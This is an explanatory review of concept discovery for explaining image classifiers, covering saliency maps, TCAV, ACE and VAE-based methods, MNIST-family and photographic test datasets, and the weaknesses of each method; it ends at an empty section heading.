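# Concept discovery for explaining image classifiers: methods, MNIST test cases and evaluation

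## What it means to explain an image classifier by its concepts

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a list of bird species. Almost every classifier in use today is a neural network, which learns from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. Its owner can inspect every number inside it, but there may be millions of them, and reading them doesn't explain why the network assigned a particular picture to a particular class. Concept-based explanation tries to explain these decisions using parts and properties that people already recognise, such as a stripe, a wing or a pen stroke. In concept discovery, an algorithm must find the parts and properties by itself, because no one has labelled which images contain them.

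### From pixels to probabilities

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a widely used collection of scanned digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives a list of 784 grey values. The network processes this list in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results on. These results are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right answers.

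*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) uses a small classifier trained on four digits: 1, 4, 7 and 9. Each image is first enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. The first layer turns the image into 32 grids of 16 by 16 activations, and the next turns those into 64 grids of 8 by 8. An activation at the top left of a grid depends on the top left of the image. Later layers reduce these grids to 64 numbers with no spatial layout, and the last layer produces four scores, one per digit.

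A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(7) = exp(s₇) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₄) + exp(s₇) + exp(s₉))

Suppose the classifier gives our image a score of 6 for the digit 7, 4 for the digit 1, 2 for the digit 9 and 1 for the digit 4. It then assigns a probability of 86% to a 7, 12% to a 1, and very little to the other two. The probability of a 7 can rise without any new evidence for a 7 if the score for a 1 drops.

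Most explanation methods cut the network in two at a layer the researcher chooses. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the image x into activations and g turns the activations into an output. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) observe that work on h mostly targets the top layers, because these are more likely to hold anything meaningful.

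Methods throughout this field also use the gradient, which lists, for each pixel, how much the score for 7 would change if that pixel became slightly darker. Back-propagation computes the whole gradient in a single pass from the output back to the input, but it requires access to the network's weights.

### What a saliency map shows and leaves out

The gradient gives the simplest kind of explanation, the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the case where a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. They therefore drew the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as a picture, with the influential pixels bright.

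If the map for our 7 is bright along the top stroke, a reader learns that those pixels mattered, and very little else. The stroke may have counted because it is horizontal, because it meets the diagonal in a sharp corner, or because the empty space below it rules out a 9. The map also shows absolute values, so a bright pixel could be one where extra ink would help the 7 or hurt it. Tran and colleagues add that a map offers only one explanation per image and can't show what separates the predicted class from the others. Their own method found a top stroke whose presence distinguishes a 7 from a 1, which is how a person would explain the difference.

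The problem is worse in photographs because several properties can overlap in one place. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) points out that a map highlighting a golf ball doesn't show whether the classifier detected the dimples, the round shape or both. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for quite different birds look almost identical.

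Experiments also provide some evidence that people misread these maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the concept-testing method TCAV, used pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each. Varying the noise in the pictures and captions produced some classifiers that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object. Fifty people then judged from saliency maps which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that people who got TCAV's concept scores instead were almost always right. That comparison rather favors concepts, since a high score next to the word "caption" more or less states the answer, but the near-chance result for the maps doesn't depend on the comparison.

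It is also an old result, about the saliency methods of 2017. But the complaint persists in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the difficulty of linking pixel importance to anything meaningful. *ConEx* still uses maps, but draws a separate one for each concept it discovers, showing where the concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

### What counts as a concept

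*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions of a concept: a meaningful region of an image, anything that natural language can describe, or a high-level feature that people can interpret and that is important for the model's decision. The last definition conflates a fact about images with a claim about the classifier. Kůr and colleagues define a concept more simply as a function that assigns every image a number between 0 and 1. The concept "has a top stroke" would assign 1 to a typical 7, 0 to a bare vertical 1, and something in between to a 1 with a long flag. Whether the classifier uses the stroke is then a separate question, which can be tested.

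An algorithm needs the concept in numerical form, and researchers have settled on three such forms. The most common is a direction in the space of activations. If a layer produces 64 numbers per image, each image is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and images with a top stroke may lie further along some direction w than images without one. The concept counts as present when w · h(x) + b is above zero, where h(x) is the layer's output for image x and b is an offset. One could use a single neuron instead, but as Lee and colleagues note, that overlooks how networks spread information over many units.

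A concept can also be a cluster of image patches. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes the best-known example, a 2019 method called ACE. It cuts images into small regions, runs these through the network and groups the ones whose activations lie close together. On our digits, it might group top strokes cut from hundreds of different 7s. ACE then takes the centre of the cluster as the concept's vector, so in practice clusters and directions are closely related. The practical advantage of a cluster is that people can look at the real patches in it.

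The remaining form, the latent factor, belongs to a generative model separate from the classifier. This model is often a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress each digit into a few numbers and redraw the digit from them. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train such a model so that some factors have a large influence on the classifier's output while the rest only help to draw realistic digits. Changing one influential factor and redrawing the image might remove the top stroke of a 7. This shows how the classifier's output responds to a change in the image, not how the classifier represents strokes internally. Schwalbe also warns that factors learned without labels need not match any idea a person has.

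### Where the concepts come from, and when

Post-hoc methods explain a trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts in from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and then classifies the image from those alone. The advantage is that the explanation is part of how the model reaches its answer. However, this approach doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, note that the bottleneck often lowers accuracy.

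Methods of either kind may be supervised or unsupervised. In a supervised search, such as TCAV, people specify the concepts, usually by supplying example images. *CRAFT* (2022) lists the need to collect images for every concept as a drawback. Limited coverage is arguably a bigger drawback than the effort involved, because a supervised search can only confirm or reject concepts that somebody thought to test.

 

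An unsupervised search has no such limit, but the concepts it finds are unnamed, so users have to work out what they mean. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes the same problem with built-in models.

Concept discovery in its usual sense is post-hoc and unsupervised. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, divides the work into four steps: record a layer's activations, learn recurring patterns in them, attach a human-readable label to each pattern, and estimate how much each pattern contributes to the predictions. For the second step, *FACE* (2025) mentions two standard tools, clustering and matrix factorisation, typically applied to images from a single class. For the 7s in MNIST, that would mean collecting activations for a few thousand images and finding which patterns recur.

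### How much of the classifier a method must see

Recording activations requires a copy of the network, which people often don't have. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCCAM* that deployed systems and commercial services normally accept an image and return an answer, hiding everything in between. Where a method can be used therefore depends greatly on whether it needs only the outputs, the outputs and their gradients, or the activations.

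The term "black-box" is a poor guide to how much access a method needs, because the literature uses it both for classifiers whose reasoning is hard to follow and for classifiers whose internals are inaccessible. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use "black-box classifiers" in their title but assume access to the gradient of each class probability with respect to the input. Tran and colleagues use the same term and don't discuss gradients, but in practice they need them, because they train their VAE by gradient descent on an objective that includes the classifier's output probabilities. The method of Xiong and colleagues requires more access, since it reads the activations of a hidden layer and later retrains the classifier to correct its errors.

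In principle, someone who can see only a classifier's outputs could estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. That takes 784 extra queries for an MNIST digit, which is manageable, but about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and training a generative model requires gradients for many thousands of images.

Most methods that need only the classifier's outputs remove part of an image and run the classifier again. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept that the user names. A vision-language model, trained to match images with text, retrieves 50 images that fit the concept and locates it in each one. The method then masks that region and subtracts the new class probability from the old. If masking the top stroke of our 7 lowered the probability from 86% to 30%, the stroke would score 0.56 for that image. In the method by Russo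 and colleagues, a multimodal language model proposes the concepts instead of the user, a segmentation model outlines them, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs no existing images. It generates pictures from a text prompt, checks how strongly the classifier assigns them to a class, and has language models rewrite the prompt until the probability rises.

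The candidate concepts come from the helper model's vocabulary, so this approach could easily miss a classifier's reliance on a texture with no common name. Removing a concept can also produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues object to crude deletion for this reason, comparing it to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. The problem is fairly mild for digits, since a 7 without its top stroke looks a lot like a 1, but it is more serious for an image of a bird with its head removed.

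### Used by the classifier, understood by a person

For any concept a method returns, we can ask whether the classifier uses it and whether a person can understand it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier computes. The most direct check is to change one aspect of the image, hold the others fixed, and see whether the output changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues build their definition on this check. A person understands a concept if they can recognise it across many images and say what it is.

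A concept can pass either test and fail the other. "Sky" is understandable and appears in most pictures of planes, but Tran and colleagues observe that it may play no part in the classifier's decision. They found the opposite case when they trained their generative model on MNIST with influence as the only goal. The model produced a switch that turned a 4, a 7 or a 9 into a 1, which had a large effect on the classifier but did not explain why a 1 is a 1.

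The top stroke appeared once Tran and colleagues added penalties for changing many pixels and for adding and erasing ink in the same edit. The penalties made the concepts far easier to read, but they also meant the researchers' own idea of a good concept helped shape the result. Different training runs still gave different sets of concepts, though the sets varied less with the penalties than without. Since there is no correct list to compare with and only people can confirm that a concept is meaningful, the researchers warn that users might keep retraining until they get concepts they like.

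## MNIST and the other image datasets used as test cases

Work on concept discovery often starts with handwritten digits, in large part because anyone who can read numbers can judge whether "it has a top stroke" is a good reason for calling a digit a 7. The dataset also limits what a researcher can check. Some datasets give only the class of each image, while others also record colours, body parts or stroke thickness, which the researcher can compare with the discovered concepts.

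### Where MNIST comes from

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the handwriting behind MNIST. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case* that 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote NIST's training digits and 500 high-school students wrote its test digits, which were considerably harder to classify. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges mixed the two groups so that training and test images would resemble each other. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

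Hundreds of papers have reported scores on the same 10,000 MNIST test images, so those scores may overstate how well classifiers handle new digits. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. They trained an older network, LeNet-5, on MNIST, and it misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. The official scores therefore slightly overstate accuracy, but the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same, so overuse of the test images is a fairly minor problem when comparing methods.

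### Tasks built from the digits

Concept discovery papers often replace the usual task of classifying all ten digits with a smaller or more structured one. The simplest is telling a 3 from an 8. They differ mainly on the left, where an 8 closes the loops that a 3 leaves open, so one or two concepts should be enough to explain the decision. Tran and colleagues describe this task as common and easier than their own, which uses the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. These four digits all contain a long downstroke and differ in what is attached to it. Explaining a classifier for them requires more concepts because there are more pairs of digits to distinguish.

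MNIST has no labels for strokes, so a person has to judge whether discovered stroke concepts are any good. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with two tasks that treat whole digits as the concepts. In the even/odd task, the classifier takes one digit and predicts whether it is even. In the addition task, it takes an image of two digits side by side, 56 by 28 pixels, and predicts their sum, from 0 to 18. MNIST already labels the digits, so researchers can measure how well the discovered concepts match those labels.

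This comparison assumes that the classifier first recognises the digit and then determines whether it is even or odd, as a person would. A network trained only to separate even from odd digits could group the shapes differently, and a method that accurately reported those groups would then score poorly.

Each TripleMNIST image contains three digits, giving 1,000 classes from 000 to 999. In *SurroCBM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) use nine of these classes, made only from the digits 0, 1 and 5. They train classifiers for four tasks: identifying the first digit, whether the whole number is even, whether the last two digits are equal, and the sum of all three. We know in advance which digits matter for each task. For example, whether the number is even depends only on the last digit, so an explanation that also relies on the first digit includes something unnecessary.

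Using only nine numbers weakens the test somewhat. Three digits with three possible values each allow 27 combinations, so with only nine of them the digits can't vary independently. A concept that tracks one digit may also partly predict another.

### Letters, clothes, colours and measured strokes

*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) extends MNIST's format to handwritten letters. It contains 814,255 characters from NIST's larger collection, converted into 28 by 28 images. NIST lists a Letters version with 145,600 characters in 26 classes of equal size. Letters share strokes more systematically than digits do. For example, an E without its bottom stroke is an F, and an E without its middle stroke looks like a C. Tran and colleagues use the letters A to F, which include both pairs. However, the Letters version merges each capital with its small letter, so its class for A also contains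 "a", which has a quite different shape. The version with 62 classes separates capitals from small letters.

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) replaces the digits with clothes from the online shop Zalando. It shrinks front-view product pictures of 70,000 items to the MNIST format, with ten classes such as trousers, coats and sneakers. The best classifier in the paper's comparison classified 89.7% of the clothes correctly, against 97.3% of the digits. Clothes have named parts, such as sleeves and collars, and some visible texture, although little of a knit or print can be seen at 28 pixels. Each item is still on an empty background, and the dataset has no labels for the parts.

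Coloured MNIST adds colour to the digits, which the classifier should ignore. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it as a two-way task, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, in which each digit is red or green and a random 25% of the labels are wrong. *Fishr* (2021) reports that green digits belong to the 5-to-9 group 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy on all three sets, while one that uses only colour gets about 85% in training and 10% on the test set. The test score therefore shows whether a classifier relied on shape or colour.

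A researcher can then check whether a discovery method reports colour as a concept. A saliency map couldn't distinguish colour from shape here, because both occupy the same pixels.

Morpho-MNIST keeps the original digits and measures them. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, enlarge each image four times, convert it to black and white, and compute how far each ink pixel lies from the nearest edge. The pixels furthest from the edges form a thin line along the middle of the stroke. The length of this line estimates the path of the pen, and twice its average distance from the edge gives the stroke's thickness. They also measure width, height and slant. The slant is the angle

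α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂)

where S₂₂ is the vertical spread of the ink and S₁₂ measures how its horizontal and vertical positions vary together.

The same measurements work on images generated by a model. To test whether a latent factor stands for thickness, researchers can change the factor, regenerate the digit and measure the stroke. Castro and colleagues also alter the digits directly, by thinning or thickening them, swelling part of a stroke or breaking it. The main limitation is that the five measurements mostly describe handwriting style. Thickness, for example, doesn't determine whether a digit is a 7, and no measurement records whether it has a top stroke.

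### Photographs of birds and everyday objects

CUB-200 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It has about 30 training images per species, compared with about 6,000 per digit in MNIST. People have also marked 312 attributes, such as the colour of the crown or the shape of the bill, and the positions of 15 body parts. De Santis and colleagues keep the 112 most balanced attributes as concepts. These annotations make CUB-200 the obvious photographic dataset for comparing discovered concepts with labelled ones. But the attributes are closely tied to species, so a concept that merely recognises one species can match several attributes fairly well.

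ImageNet is much broader, and its standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, but no concept labels. Researchers often use a reduced version, such as the first 200 classes or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. COCO contains images of everyday scenes with several objects, and includes outlines for objects of 80 kinds. These outlines are useful when the concepts are whole objects, for example when a classifier recognises a kitchen by its oven.

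PartImageNet and Pascal-Part provide masks that outline the parts of objects. PartImageNet covers about 24,000 pictures from 158 ImageNet classes and marks parts such as heads, legs and wheels. Pascal-Part covers the 20 classes of an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, but classes without a consistent set of parts, such as boats, have only an outline of the whole object. Schwalbe lists scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours as kinds of concept, and part masks cover only parts. A method that correctly found that a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes would not score for this on either dataset.

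### What the labels make it possible to test

With whole-image labels, a researcher can check whether a concept appears in the right images, but not whether it picks out the right place in them. Masks allow both checks, and also let the researcher erase part of an image and run the classifier again. Controllable factors allow more than masks do, because the researcher can change one property and leave the others alone.

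| Dataset | Class labels | Concept labels | Part masks | Controllable factors | Main tests it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy; human judgement of the concepts |
| MNIST even/odd | Yes | The digit | No | No | Match between concepts and digits |
| MNIST addition, TripleMNIST | Yes | Each digit | No | Which digits appear | Match with digits; effect of swapping one |
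| Coloured MNIST | Yes | Colour and digit | No | Colour | Whether a method reports a known shortcut |
| Morpho-MNIST | Yes | Measured stroke properties | No | Thickness, swelling, breaks | Whether a concept follows a measured property |
| CUB-200 | Yes | Attributes | No, only points on body parts | No | Match with attributes; rough location |
| ImageNet | Yes | No | No | No | Accuracy on varied photographs; human judgement |
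| COCO | Several per image | Objects | Whole objects only | No | Location and removal of objects |
| PartImageNet, Pascal-Part | Yes | Parts | Yes | No | Location and removal of parts |

None of these labels shows what a particular classifier uses.

### Why digits are a convenient place to start

Researchers use MNIST partly because it is convenient and familiar. Small networks train on it in minutes, and Castro and colleagues add that almost every software library has a tutorial for it and that results are easy to compare with earlier papers. The images are also easy to read, whereas judging a concept for a bird species or a skin lesion may take an expert. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people recognise essentially all MNIST digits, while an earlier Postal Service collection contained a fair number that nobody could read.

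The parts of a digit also appear in predictable places. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, note that a 7 almost always has its sharp corner at the top right. A short list of the strokes present is therefore nearly enough to redraw the digit, and many methods rely on redrawing to find concepts. Photographs are less predictable, since a bird, for example, may be anywhere in the frame, facing either way, against any background.

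### What success on MNIST shows

The blog post announcing the clothing dataset, also titled *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), repeats a saying among researchers, "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all," and adds that a method that does work on MNIST may still fail elsewhere. The results of Wang and colleagues support both claims. Two simple baselines with 78% and 65% accuracy on MNIST got only 6% and 4% on CUB-200. The four concept-based classifiers that did well on MNIST scored between 98.0% and 98.5%, a difference of 50 test images, but ranged from 64% to 74% on CUB-200.

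The version of a model that does better on MNIST can do worse on photographs. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their model, one that learned concepts from which it could reconstruct the image and one that learned concepts shared by images of the same class. The reconstruction version scored slightly higher on MNIST (98.3% to 98.0%) but lower on CUB-200 (69% to 74%) and on 200 ImageNet classes (72% to 80%). Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the fixed layout of the digits, which is also what makes them convenient.

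High accuracy is also weak evidence that a method has found good concepts. In the even/odd results of De Santis and colleagues, five of six concept-based methods reached roughly 96% to 98% accuracy, but the match between their concepts and the ten digits ranged from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. On the addition task, accuracy itself varied much more, from 18% to 75%. Part of the problem with MNIST is therefore that the task is easy, and a harder task built from the same images can be quite informative.

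MNIST images have no texture or background, so even harder tasks built from them can't test whether a method would reveal that a classifier recognises planes by the sky. Some methods also rely on assumptions that only suit such images. For example, Tran and colleagues use a penalty, meant for grey-scale images, that discourages adding and erasing ink in the same edit. In a photograph, removing an object means filling in whatever was behind it, which will usually make some pixels lighter and others darker.

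Another objection is that the parts of a digit are already visible in the raw pixels. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021), a blog post, tested how well the single best pixel separates each pair of classes. One pixel could tell a 0 from a 1 with 99% accuracy, and even a 3 from a 5 with 76%. Switching to clothes doesn't solve the problem, since one pixel reached 90% accuracy on 33 of the 45 pairs in Fashion-MNIST, compared with 15 in MNIST.

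A method could find strokes from the images alone, without revealing anything about the classifier. Tran and colleagues checked for this by removing the classifier's influence and running their method again, and their model then failed to find concepts that changed the prediction. I want to see the same check in any paper that presents strokes as its main result.

Digit classifiers can also depend on details that no one would list as a concept, such as a small shift in position, which a list of strokes would leave out. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits did substantially worse on the standard test images.

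### MNIST in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MNIST, though not always as their main evidence. Tran and colleagues (2021) tested only on datasets in the MNIST format, and Pan and colleagues (2023) only on MNIST and TripleMNIST. De Santis and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets, including the MNIST even/odd and addition tasks, CUB-200, Tiny ImageNet and medical images of skin. Outside concept discovery, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) tests a quantum machine-learning design on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of small colour photographs. These examples are too few to show how common MNIST still is.

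## Clustering image patches and testing directions in the network

Much of post-hoc concept discovery follows the approach of ACE, a 2019 method that groups image patches by their activations. ACE takes its scoring step from TCAV, an earlier supervised method, so it has most of TCAV's weaknesses as well as some of its own.

### How TCAV tests a concept

Suppose we want to know whether a digit classifier uses the top stroke to recognise a 7. Following *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, we collect images that contain a top stroke and a set of random images, run both through the network and record the activations at one layer. We then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the activations from images with the stroke. In the paper, 30 pictures from a search engine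 were enough for some concepts.

Next we measure how the score for a 7 changes when the activations move slightly along v. As before, h(x) stands for the activations of image x. If gₖ turns them into the score for class k before the softmax, the sensitivity of image x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

The gradient here lists how much the score changes with each activation, not with each pixel as in a saliency map. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity:

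TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

Take a toy layer with only two activations, the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8), and four images of a 7:

| Image | Gradient of the score for 7 | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | (3, 0) | 1.8 | Yes |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | Yes |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | No |

For image A, S = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means moving towards the concept usually raises the class score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

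Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and keeps a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, this test rejected dots as a concept for zebras despite their high score. But the test only accounts for variation in the random images, because the concept's own examples stay the same in every run. With 500 runs, it can pass a concept whose average score differs only slightly from 0.5.

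Many of the results on ImageNet classifiers made sense, such as high scores for red on fire engines and for arms on dumbbells. Others revealed biases, such as a high score for "female" on aprons. The experiment with captioned cabs and cucumbers also checked TCAV against a roughly known answer, since a classifier that relies on captions does badly without them. For cucumbers, the score for the object rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy on pictures without captions. That is good evidence for TCAV, though the case was easy because an object and a printed word look very different.

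### What a TCAV score can hide

Images C and A count equally in the table, although A's sensitivity is ten times larger. Image D's sensitivity is close to zero, so a slightly different set of random images could move it from −0.1 to 0.1 and raise the TCAV score from 0.75 to 1. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured the variance of TCAV scores for stripes, zigzags and dots on ImageNet, and found that in many settings it fell at first as random images were added, then levelled off. The proposed explanation is that the sensitivities of borderline images like D can keep changing sign even when the concept vector hardly moves.

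*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS). Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply it rises. With α = 1, our score would be 0.745, and moving D across zero would only raise it to 0.765. Using Φ makes the score more stable and takes the size of each sensitivity into account, but it doesn't help if v stands for something other than its label.

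Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested for this with Elements, a dataset of generated shapes in which they control how often colours, shapes and textures occur together. They trained a classifier on images in which only triangles could be red. The concept red got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the label depended only on stripes and triangles. The classifier recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. I am less sure, because red is real evidence for a triangle in those images, and a classifier could give it some weight without making a mistake. The TCAV score can't show whether it did. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same problem, that a concept's score includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it.

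TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues compared scores across layers and checked whether each concept appeared to help or hurt the class. For 14% of the scores from an ImageNet classifier, and 23% of those from Elements, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the majority. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, so testing several layers is safer than picking one. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers, although its main aim is to reduce the computation needed for the scores.

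A vector can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues used only examples with stripes on the left, the vector mostly depended on activations from the left of the image. This would be hard to avoid on MNIST, where a vector for "top stroke" would probably also represent "ink near the top".

### How ACE finds its own examples

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, replaced the hand-picked examples with patches that an algorithm collects. They applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, using the classifier Inception-V3. For each class, the steps are:

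1. **Segment.** Take 50 training images and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The three scales are meant to capture objects, parts and textures, and give up to 7,250 patches.
2. **Resize and pad.** Bring each patch to the classifier's input size and fill the area around it with grey.
3. **Embed.** Run the patches through the classifier and record their activations at one late layer.
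4. **Cluster.** Sort the patches into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
5. **Discard.** Keep the 40 patches nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from few images.
6. **Score.** Use the patches in each remaining cluster as the concept examples for TCAV, and rank the clusters by score.

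ACE keeps at most 25 clusters of 40 patches, or 1,000 patches in total, so if SLIC returns all 7,250, ACE discards at least 86% of them before it scores anything. It keeps a cluster if the patches come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many patches as images. These counts must refer to the clusters before trimming, since 40 patches can't outnumber 50 images.

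For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van scored low. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. A user naming concepts in advance might well not have thought of jerseys. People found the clusters coherent, and removing the five highest-scoring concepts made most correct predictions wrong.

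### Where each step can go wrong

SLIC is fast, but it can return segments that mean nothing or contain several things at once. It would probably do badly on MNIST. The strokes of a 7 form one connected white shape, and SLIC groups pixels by colour and position, so it would cut the shape at the corner only by chance.

The resized patches also look unlike the whole photographs Inception-V3 was trained on, so its activations for an enlarged piece of car window on grey may differ from those for the same window on a car. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions. The scoring step has a similar mismatch, because ACE learns the concept vector from patches but computes the gradients on whole images. If the random examples are also whole photographs, the linear classifier could separate them from the patches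 by the grey border alone.

The grey has a value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero. This is a reasonable choice, but the patch still has an artificial outline where it meets the grey, and the network may respond to that outline. For MNIST, black would be the natural fill because it matches the background. But part of a 7's downstroke on black looks like a 1, so the padding could create evidence for a different digit.

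The clustering depends on several numbers that the researchers picked. Every class starts with 25 clusters, whether its images show a plain object or a crowded street. In one case ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. The classifier may represent them differently, or k-means may have split one concept into three. Ghorbani and colleagues tried two other clustering algorithms and chose k-means because it gave the best results, but that judgment is partly subjective because there is no correct list of concepts to compare the results with.

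The rule against rare clusters removes grass that appears in only one photograph, as intended. But it would probably also remove a watermark that appears in three of the 50 images, even if the classifier relied on it heavily in those three.

Finally, a derivative only describes the effect of a very small change to one concept while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the score for a 7 is t × d, where t is the strength of the top stroke and d is the strength of the diagonal. If both are 1, increasing either one raises the score, so TCAV counts both as helpful but doesn't show that each is useless without the other. The score may also level off once a stroke is clear enough. The derivative is then zero, and TCAV doesn't count the stroke as helpful, although erasing it could change the prediction.

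### Better patches and other ways to score them

Several later methods keep ACE's plan but change the patches. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) merges very small or irregular segments with a neighbour of similar hue. It also argues that plain k-means works poorly because some concepts spread over a much larger region of activation space than others. The method first creates far more clusters than it needs, then groups the cluster centres by how closely they connect. Finally, a segmentation network learns to reproduce the resulting labels from whole images, which lets it use context to correct mistakes such as a piece of wall that the clustering had labelled as sky.

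SegDiscover normally takes its activations from a network trained without class labels, so its concepts describe the images rather than a particular classifier. Users can explain their own network by using its activations instead. Even then, the final segmentation network adds a step between the concepts and the classifier, and cleaner regions aren't necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

Aghaeipoor, Asgarian and Sabokrou (2023), in *A Unified Concept-Based System for Local, Global, and Misclassification Explanations*, drop TCAV. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier to separate one class from all others, using both whole images and single segments padded with zeros. A segment's importance is the copy's score for it before the softmax. The three highest-scoring segments explain an individual image, and clustering such segments from many images gives concepts for the class. Because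 the copy is trained on segments, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs, which solves one of ACE's problems. However, the scores come from the copy, and fine-tuning may have changed what it relies on.

*ConEx*, by Elisha and colleagues, is the most recent of these methods and changes nearly every step. It starts from a list of text descriptions for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model outlines each one in the images. It then keeps the descriptions that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. For convolutional networks, it passes the patch's outline through the layers along with the image and keeps only activations that come from inside the outline. This avoids a large area of fill, though a thin band around the patch still needs values, which ConEx takes from the average of neighbouring pixels. The concept vector is the difference between two averages:

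v = (mean activations of patches with the concept) − (mean activations of patches with other concepts)

Both averages come from patches, so the vector can't simply separate patches from whole photographs. ConEx also replaces the sign of a derivative with the relative drop in probability when it erases the concept's region. In the earlier example, where masking the top stroke cut the probability of a 7 from 86% to 30%, the weight would be 0.56 / 0.86 = 0.65. This captures large changes that a derivative misses, but erasing a region again produces unfamiliar images. The text descriptions also limit the concepts to a fixed vocabulary, a limit that ACE avoided.

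### Concepts as curved regions

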